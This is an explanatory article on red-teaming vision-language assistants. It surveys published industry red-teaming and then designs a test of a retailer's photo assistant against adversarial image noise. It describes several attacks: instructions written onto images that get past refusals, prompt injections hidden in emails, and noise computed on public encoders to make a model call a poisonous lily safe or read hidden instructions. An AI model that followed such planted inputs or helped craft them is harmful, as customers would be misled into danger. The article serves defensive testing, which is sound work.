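Red-teamers play the attacker to find a product's weaknesses. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft does this. The company set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security flaws and to try evasion attacks, such as adversarial noise, on older models. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team tested more than 100 generative AI products.

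The team recommends starting from the harm a product could do and working back to the attacks that could cause it. It also recommends "break-fix cycles", repeated rounds of attack and repair. The team automates much of the work, which lets it send the same prompt many times and estimate how often it causes a failure.

Bullwinkel and colleagues present five case studies. In one, a vision-language model often obeyed instructions that testers had written on top of a picture, although it usually refused the same request as typed text. The other four concern an automated scam, a chatbot's replies to people in distress, gender bias in an image generator and a conventional software flaw. None measures how often an altered picture leads to a false answer.

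Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini with prompt injections hidden in material such as emails. Two defences that had looked promising against fixed attacks were much less effective against attacks adapted to them.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time to search automatically for jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its report on the model's safety tests. The company continues these attacks after release. When somebody reports a jailbreak, it reproduces the attack, repairs the weakness and tests again.

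OpenAI's image tests for GPT-5.6 check whether a picture and a text together lead the model to produce prohibited content, such as hate or extremism, so a model that called a poisonous plant harmless would pass. The table of contents of the GPT-5.6 system card lists only jailbreaks and prompt injection under robustness. OpenAI also replayed past ChatGPT conversations to predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave after release, but left out those that contained more than text. OpenAI again reports greater robustness to jailbreaks for the later GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for robustness to prompt injection.

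Cisco, a maker of network equipment, has come closer to the test needed here. According to eSecurity Planet's *Cisco Reveals Security Gaps in Vision Language Models*, Cisco researchers computed noise on several open embedding models and tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 12.5%, or about 32/255. They wanted to make badly degraded text readable to the models but still hard for people to read, which would help an attacker hide instructions. The same procedure could test for false descriptions if it used different targets.

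### Would a real attacker bother with noise?

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to try simple attacks first, because real attackers do. They cite a 2022 study by Apruzzese and colleagues, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, which examined 100 web pages that had apparently evaded a phishing detector. The attackers used methods such as cropping, masking or stretching company logos. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients.

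*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems that detect intruders in computer networks. Attackers can't access those models' gradients, and outsiders aren't meant to query the systems at all. Neither obstacle protects a customer-facing assistant, because anyone can send it pictures and gradients from public encoders are often good enough for an attack.

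A stronger argument is that attackers avoid methods that take a lot of resources because simpler ones still work, as Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest. But the resources needed to compute noise are falling sharply, and a simpler method can replace it only if it achieves the same goal.

Zhang and colleagues accept that stickers and other visible tricks often work just as well when only a machine has to be fooled. But they argue that invisibility matters once people trust a model's answer, because users cannot tell that the model is responding as if to a different picture. A shopper would notice the word "Rolex" pasted across a $50 watch but would have no reason to doubt a photograph that looks ordinary.

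Adversarial noise offers an attacker little advantage over simpler tricks unless a person looks at the picture and relies on the assistant's answer. For example, if only the assistant examines refund photographs, a customer who wants a refund for an undamaged vase can edit a crack into the photograph or send a picture of another vase. A company should therefore test its refund process for edited pictures first, and test for adversarial noise where customers ask about pictures that come from strangers.

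None of these works documents a confirmed case of anyone outside research using computed noise to make a chatbot state a falsehood. Such cases could easily go unnoticed, because the victim sees a normal picture and the company may keep only a compressed copy. Still, the lack of documented cases is a good reason to keep the test small and run cheaper tests alongside it.

### An assistant for a garden retailer

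Suppose a home and garden retailer offers an assistant that answers questions about photographs. Customers ask what a plant is, whether a product is safe around children or pets, and whether a damaged delivery qualifies for a refund. The assistant runs on a commercial vision-language model, so the retailer has only black-box access.

A vulnerability assessment is a planned search for weaknesses, with recorded results, repairs and retests. It starts with a list of the ways a picture can reach the model.

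| How the picture arrives | Who could alter it | Who would be misled |
|---|---|---|
| The customer sends it with a refund claim | The customer | The retailer |
| The customer uploads a picture from a website or chat | Whoever posted or sent it | The customer |
| An outside seller adds it to the catalogue | The seller | Customers comparing products |
| The assistant finds it in a web search | The website's owner | The customer |

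Typed questions and voice messages are also input channels, but they need their own tests, with reworded questions and short sounds.

The retailer then writes a threat model for the most worrying channel. In it, the attacker sells plants on a second-hand website and wants buyers to believe that a lily, which is poisonous to cats, is harmless. The attacker can compute noise on public encoders and test pictures with an ordinary customer account before posting one, but doesn't know the assistant's internal instructions or exactly how a buyer will phrase the question. The photograph also has to look normal.

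### Photographs and targets

The retailer takes 50 photographs of plants and products that could cause harm if the assistant mistook them for something safe. New photographs are better than catalogue pictures, which may have been in the model's training data. Some should show printed labels. Legible text makes the attack harder, so a test without labels would exaggerate the risk for labelled products.

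Several employees answer the question about each photograph before any model does. If they disagree, the retailer replaces the picture, because a wrong answer to an unclear question proves little. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) screened the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* in a similar way. Four people answered each initial question independently, and the researchers kept it only if at least three were right. They removed 115 of the remaining 251 groups of questions after a further check for unclear questions, wrong reference answers and similar faults.

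Each photograph gets three targets. For the lily, they could be pictures of a spider plant, an African violet and a moth orchid, none of which is poisonous to cats. The retailer should choose targets by a fixed rule, such as one similar-looking plant and two drawn at random from a list of safe plants, because testers who choose by hand may favour pairs they expect to succeed or fail. It should also avoid using the same three targets for all 50 photographs, since one unusually difficult target would then affect a third of the results.

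The tester uploads each target picture first and replaces any that the assistant doesn't call safe.

The test now has 150 pairs of photographs and targets. The tester asks about each altered picture five times, in a new conversation each time, because the answers can vary:

50 photographs × 3 targets × 5 runs = 750 queries per noise budget

Testing at noise budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 would bring the total to 2,250 queries. Testing at several budgets is more useful than testing at one because it shows how visible the noise has to be before the assistant fails.

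### Surrogates and tools

The tester computes the noise by embedding matching on several public encoders, preferably of different designs. The tester must then upload the pictures through the same page customers use, so that they undergo any compression and resizing the product applies. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attack on a model alone may not work on the finished product, and that testers who ignore the rest of the product can miss serious weaknesses.

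If no attack succeeds, the assistant may be robust or the tester may have made a mistake. To find out which, the tester also gives the altered pictures to an open vision-language model that is known to be vulnerable and whose encoder wasn't among the surrogates. If the noise fails there too, the tester should check the calculation before drawing conclusions about the assistant.

Open-source tools can help with parts of this work. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library that IBM started, contains PGD and many other attacks. Most of its image attacks target classifiers, so the tester may have to write the code that matches embeddings. Nvidia's garak sends language models prepared prompts to look for jailbreaks, prompt injections, false claims and other problems.

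Microsoft's PyRIT is best suited to organising the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that it included prompt collections, ways of varying prompts, automated attacks and tools for scoring answers, including answers that contain images. The attacks they name are conversational jailbreaks, but users can add their own. A tester could therefore compute the noise separately and use PyRIT to send the altered images and score the answers.

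### Controls

Every photograph also goes to the assistant five times without noise, which takes 250 queries. These answers show how often the assistant is wrong when no one is attacking it.

A second control uses random noise of the same size as the computed noise. PGD often changes pixel values by the full budget, ε. If a tester instead draws each change at random from between −ε and +ε, the typical change is only about 58% of ε (ε/√3), so the random noise is weaker than the noise it is meant to match. Shuffling the computed noise's values among the pixels is fairer, because it keeps the size of every change but destroys the pattern. With one shuffled-noise copy of each photograph per budget, this control needs another 250 queries per budget.

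The complete test then has 3 × (750 + 250) + 250 = 3,250 queries. At ten cents each, they would cost $325, probably much less than paying the people who run the test.

Suppose the assistant calls something dangerous safe in 5 of 250 answers about the original photographs (2%), 6 of 250 with random noise (2.4%) and 60 of 750 with adversarial noise (8%). Adversarial noise adds 5.6 percentage points compared with random noise, which corresponds to about 42 of the 60 false answers. The other 18 would probably have occurred anyway.

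The five errors that occurred without noise also need attention, because any customer could run into them. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker elicits it.

### Telling an attack from ordinary inconsistency

Kelly and colleagues measured how unreliable leading models are when nobody attacks them. They tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising. They grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and asked each question six times. The best five models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But on average they had only an 86% chance of getting a whole set right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. Across all 18 models, about 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture.

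These error rates are probably higher than a retailer would measure, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions on which at least one earlier model had failed. Their results are more useful for deciding what counts as evidence of an attack.

Many ordinary errors are as persistent as the false answers an attack produces. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had been random, it would have answered a question correctly four times in a row about 91.5% of the time (0.978⁴). It actually did so 97.5% of the time, so its errors must have been concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. If an assistant gives five identical false answers about an altered photograph of a lily, the tester therefore has to compare them with its answers about the original photograph before concluding that the noise caused them.

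A second model isn't a reliable check either. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, so a false answer shared by two models can still be an ordinary error.

The content of a false answer is more informative than the fact that it is false. In 40% of cases where a model failed a question, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. An ordinary error about the lily might be a miscounted flower or a related species. If the assistant calls it a moth orchid, the target the tester chose in advance, an attack is a much better explanation. The tester should therefore record separately whether the answer is false and whether it matches the target.

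More reasoning is unlikely to remove the ordinary errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its reliability rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on groups of mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions.

### Scoring and severity

With 3,250 answers, the retailer will want a language model to do most of the scoring. This judge should receive the question, the answer and a written description of the real object, but not the altered picture, which could mislead it too. It also shouldn't know which answers belong to the controls. It sorts each answer into one of four categories:

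- correct
- false in the way the attacker intended
- false in another way
- no clear answer, including refusals

Refusals need their own category because they aren't false statements. Kelly and colleagues counted them as failures, which suits a test of reliability but would distort a test for false output.

People should then check every answer in the second category and a random sample of the rest. Automated scoring can work well for simple questions. When Kelly and colleagues had another model review the answers marked wrong in their test, it flagged only about 3% as possibly correct. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found language models less reliable as judges in specialised fields such as medicine. The retailer would need somebody who knows plants to check an answer about a poisonous plant.

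The retailer also decides before the test how serious each error would be and what should follow from it.

| Severity | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The assistant says a lily is safe for a cat | Repair after one confirmed success |
| Serious | The assistant recommends the wrong charger for a garden tool | Repair if more than 2% of pairs succeed |
| Minor | The assistant names the wrong variety of rose | Record and review at the next test |

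One success is enough in the critical category because an attacker can reuse a working picture. For the same reason, a pair counts as a success if the target falsehood appears in any of the five runs. Five runs will still miss some weak attacks. If a picture causes a false answer 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five runs will show it.

### What a test without any success can prove

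Suppose none of the 150 pairs succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero, because the tester may have been lucky. If the rate is p and the pairs are independent, the chance of no success is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. At a rate of 2% this chance is about 5%, so the tester can rule out rates above about 2% with 95% confidence. The general shortcut is called the rule of three:

upper limit ≈ 3 / number of independent trials

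For 150 pairs, this gives 3/150 = 2%.

A rate of 2% may sound safe, but an attacker can try more than once. With 50 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the tester would need 300 independent pairs without a successful attack, and for 0.1% about 3,000. The five runs per pair don't lower the limit, because five answers about one picture are not five separate attacks. It would therefore be wrong to divide 3 by all 750 queries and report a limit of 0.4%.

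The rule also applies to published results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were independent and typical, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. In a different test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%. Reporting the number of attempts makes such a figure much easier to interpret.

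The retailer's 150 pairs aren't fully independent either, because each photograph appears in three of them. All three attacks on the lily photograph may fail because the lily has a legible label, or succeed because the photograph is blurred. A third attack on the same photograph therefore adds less information than an attack on a new one.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the results for one photograph are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With three pairs per photograph, the effective number of independent pairs is

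150 / (1 + 2ρ)

| Correlation | Effective pairs | Upper limit | Attacker's chance in 50 tries at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 2.0% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 107 | 2.8% | 76% |
| 1 | 50 | 6.0% | 95% |

Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 within their groups of related questions for the 12 best models. Those figures are for ordinary errors, and the correlation could well be higher for three attacks on one photograph. A test in which no attack succeeds can't measure this correlation, because every pair has the same result. The cautious choice is to count photographs instead of pairs and report an upper limit of 6%. If the retailer can do more work, 150 photographs with one target each would be more informative than 50 with three.

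When some attacks succeed, the tester can allow for the correlation by resampling. A computer draws 50 photographs at random from the original 50, with repeats allowed, keeps all three results for each and recalculates the success rate. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of these rates gives a confidence interval. Kelly and colleagues used this method for most of their figures, drawing whole groups of questions. The method doesn't work when every result is the same, because every round then gives the same rate, so they used a different formula for those cases. For a model that solved at least one question in all 136 groups, that formula gave an interval from 97.3% to 100%.

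These limits apply only to the attack the tester used. An attacker who has a better method, or who picks photographs that are unusually easy to attack, could succeed more often.

### Repair and retest

If the assistant tells the tester that the lily is safe, the retailer should report the failure to the model's supplier but can't count on a quick fix, since xAI hadn't replied to Zhang and colleagues when they published. The retailer can't retrain a commercial model's encoder, so it has to change the product around the model.

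For questions about poisoning, the assistant could ask the customer to type the name on the plant's label, then look that name up in a database instead of relying on the picture. If the plant has no label, the assistant could decline to call it safe and refer the customer to a vet or poison centre. It could also ask for a new photograph taken in the app, which helps a buyer who has the plant at home but not one who has only the seller's picture.

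After a repair, the tester repeats the old attacks, computes new noise designed to defeat the repair, and adds photographs that nobody used while developing it. The new noise is needed because a repair such as a compression step might disable all the old pictures but fail against an adaptive attack. Asking about unaltered photographs again is just as important, because a repair can make the assistant less useful and still pass the attack test, for example by making it refuse every question about plants.

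Small differences between two tests can be due to chance. Suppose attacks succeeded in 12 of the 150 pairs before the repair and 5 afterwards. The retailer compares the results pair by pair and finds that 9 attacks stopped working, 2 new ones started and 3 worked both times. Only the 11 changes help show whether the repair had an effect. If it had none, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 would occur about 6.5% of the time. The result is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that the repair worked, and correlation between pairs that share a photograph makes it weaker still.

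### When to test again

Testing once a year would be far too infrequent because new models come out so often. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reported in November 2026 that Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. All 18 models in Kelly and colleagues' main comparison had come out since 21 July 2026, about four months before the paper.

The retailer should therefore link tests to events and use the calendar only as a backstop.

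| Trigger | Test | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | Full test | 3,250 |
| A changed encoder or image resizing step | Full test with newly computed noise | 3,250 |
| A newly published attack | One noise budget, with both controls | 1,250 |
| Three months since the last full test | Full test with some new photographs | 3,250 |

**A new model version** can arrive without the retailer choosing it. Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to Kelly and colleagues. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which kept their names. Where the supplier allows it, the retailer should stay on a specific version and switch only after the new one has passed its tests.

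To detect unannounced changes, the retailer can send the same 20 stored pictures every day, half of them altered. One different answer means little, because answers vary even when nothing has changed. If several answers change on the same day and stay changed, the retailer should ask the supplier what happened and run the full test.

**A changed resizing step** alters the noise that reaches the encoder. Reducing a photograph from 3,000 to 1,000 pixels wide typically merges each block of nine pixels into one. This largely cancels out noise that raises some pixel values in a block and lowers others, but noise that shifts them all the same way survives. Old altered pictures may stop working after the change even though the assistant is no safer, so the tester has to compute new noise for the new size. Changes to the encoder are harder to detect because suppliers of commercial models don't usually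 announce them, which is another reason to treat every model update as a possible change of encoder.

**A newly published attack** can make an old test result obsolete even if the assistant hasn't changed. Someone at the retailer or a contractor should check new research once a month for attacks that work on commercial models at the noise budgets in the test. The smaller test in the table is enough to compare a new attack with the old one on the same photographs. If the new attack does clearly better, it replaces the old one in the full test.

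**The calendar limit** covers anything the other triggers miss, such as an unannounced update that didn't change the assistant's answers about the 20 stored pictures. The three-month limit is a judgement, and is half the interval that the EU's Code of Practice sets for the most capable models. A retailer whose assistant only suggests flowerpots could wait longer, but one whose assistant answers questions about poisons should keep to the limit and replace some of its test photographs each time, so that repairs don't become tailored to the test.
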